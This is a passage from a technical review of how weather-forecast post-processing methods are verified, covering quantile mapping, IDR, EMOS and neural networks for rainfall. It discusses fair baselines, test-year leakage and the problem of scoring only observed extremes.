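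Averaged over the region from June 2023 to June 2024, the raw forecasts of daily rainfall became worse than climatology after two to three days. Mapping brought their CRPS close to or below climatology's. IDR did better and still beat climatology at seven days. It used only the ensemble mean, which contains less information about the day's weather than the full ensemble used in the mapping, so its advantage must have come mostly from modelling the relation between forecasts and outcomes. Sampling noise in the 50 mapped members would explain a difference of only about 2%.

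The equal sample sizes still put the mapping at a disadvantage. Fitting IDR to more than about 10,000 points was computationally impractical, so the study limited the mapping to the same number for consistency, although mapping can easily use far more. Each correction also covered a whole category of places, so the mapping couldn't use the local detail that helped it in some of the American tests. A mapping with local CDFs from a longer record might have performed closer to IDR.

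Researchers need to handle test years as carefully as training data. The East African study also tested a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), a neural network that generates possible rainfall maps from the ECMWF forecast. The researchers trained some versions of it after seeing other cGAN results for the first test year. A second test year, from September 2024, gives a cleaner check because they had trained every model before seeing that year's data. Fahad and Singh made all their design choices using 2020 and kept 2021–2025 for testing.

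Real-time forecasts are the strongest protection against overfitting, because nobody can tune a method to weather that has not happened yet. Guan and colleagues entered a combination of PBC forecasts in ECMWF's AI Weather Quest competition, where it ranked first for every variable and lead time from September to November 2025. The debiased rainfall forecasts of all six participating national and international centres did worse than climatology there. The competition period was only 13 weeks, but the results confirm that ECMWF is not the only centre whose debiased rainfall forecasts are weak.

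### Extremes and false alarms

Fahad and Singh scored quantile mapping only on cases chosen because an extreme had occurred. They fitted a separate mapping for each variable, grid cell and lead week, and applied it to the four raw members. They kept the correction constant beyond the range of past forecasts. The table shows how much each method lowered the CRPS of the raw forecasts three and four weeks ahead in these extreme cases.

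| Variable | Quantile mapping | Flow matching, four members |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | About 7% | 13–19% |
| Temperature | 18–19% | 25–29% |

Quantile mapping achieved roughly two thirds of the new method's improvement for temperature and less than half for rainfall. But choosing cases by their outcome, such as only days with heavy rain, leaves out false alarms. Suppose heavy rain falls on 10% of days. On those days, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while one who always gives 10% scores 0.81. Over all days, the scores are 0.25 and 0.09, so the second forecaster is much better.

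Similarly, the new method's CRPS for rainfall was better on observed extremes, but its unconditional Brier skill for heavy rain was close to zero after the first week. Fahad and Singh acknowledge that they still need to compare it with mapping or EMOS over all cases. Guan and colleagues' test on 543 floods has the same limitation because it includes only floods that happened. Their test of the highest and lowest quintiles is more convincing because it covers all dates. Four weeks ahead, PBC's Brier skill was 44–54% higher than that of the debiased forecasts for temperature and more than twice as high for rainfall.

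A fair test also needs both methods to use the same rule for extremes. In the West African tests described earlier, the mapping's error was about 50% larger with the worst rule than with the best, so beating a mapping that uses the worst rule would show little about a newer method.

Sagna and colleagues dealt with this by applying the same mapping design to every method except climatology. They estimated daily rainfall from reanalysis data, so they were testing downscaling, not forecasting. They fitted the mappings on the 2019 and 2020 rainy seasons and tested them on 2021–2024. The table compares ERA5 rainfall with two neural networks, DeepESD and a U-Net. The detection score is the number of hits (correctly predicted cases of at least 40 mm) divided by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms.

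| Method | Error before mapping (mm per day) | Error after | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 rainfall | 10.71 | 10.83 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| DeepESD | 8.88 | 10.10 | 0.143 | 0.184 |
| U-Net | 8.61 | 9.96 | 0.162 | 0.186 |

Before quantile mapping, the U-Net was clearly better than DeepESD at detecting heavy rain. Afterwards, they were almost equal, so most of the difference had come from DeepESD's stronger dry bias. Both networks were still better than ERA5 after mapping. Without the mapping, a reader could mistake a difference in bias for a difference in how well the networks locate heavy rain.

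With the mapping, the U-Net detected 35% of the cases above 40 mm instead of 20%, but the share of its heavy-rain predictions that were false alarms rose from 53% to 72%. The East African study found a similar trade-off. The cGAN had produced too little very heavy rain, and mapping its output corrected the distribution but worsened the CRPS. This would look like an improvement if a study reported only the bias or the distribution, so studies also need to report the CRPS or Brier score and a reliability diagram.

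### Weighted mapping and EMOS as stronger tests

Almost any method trained on past pairs of forecasts and observations has an advantage over plain quantile mapping when the ensemble is overconfident. Weighted quantile mapping and EMOS also use those pairs, so a method that beats them with the same data must be learning something more, such as how errors depend on the wind or how rainfall at one place relates to rainfall nearby.

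In East Africa, the cGAN, a neural network, was much better than plain quantile mapping. But its average CRPS was about the same as that of IDR, a simple regression that used only the ensemble mean of rainfall, even though the cGAN's inputs also included winds, humidity and cloud. The cGAN's practical advantage is that it produces whole maps of possible rainfall, which IDR does not.

Studies that turn a single forecast into an ensemble need a similar check. Sagna and colleagues built a ten-member generative ensemble on top of a U-Net and lowered the CRPS by 25%. The U-Net alone gave one value, which cannot express uncertainty. If forecast errors are normally distributed, replacing a single value with a normal distribution of the right width lowers the CRPS by 29% without changing the central forecast. Rainfall errors are not normal, but applying EMOS or IDR to the U-Net's output would show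 how much of the 25% reduction is possible without a generative network.

Neither of the stronger baselines is best in every setting. Pooled rank weights can miss local differences in overconfidence, and Wilks and Hamill found that regressions fitted to too few cases can do worse than climatology. A study with a short record should therefore also include plain mapping and climatology, in case the stronger baseline performs worse than both.
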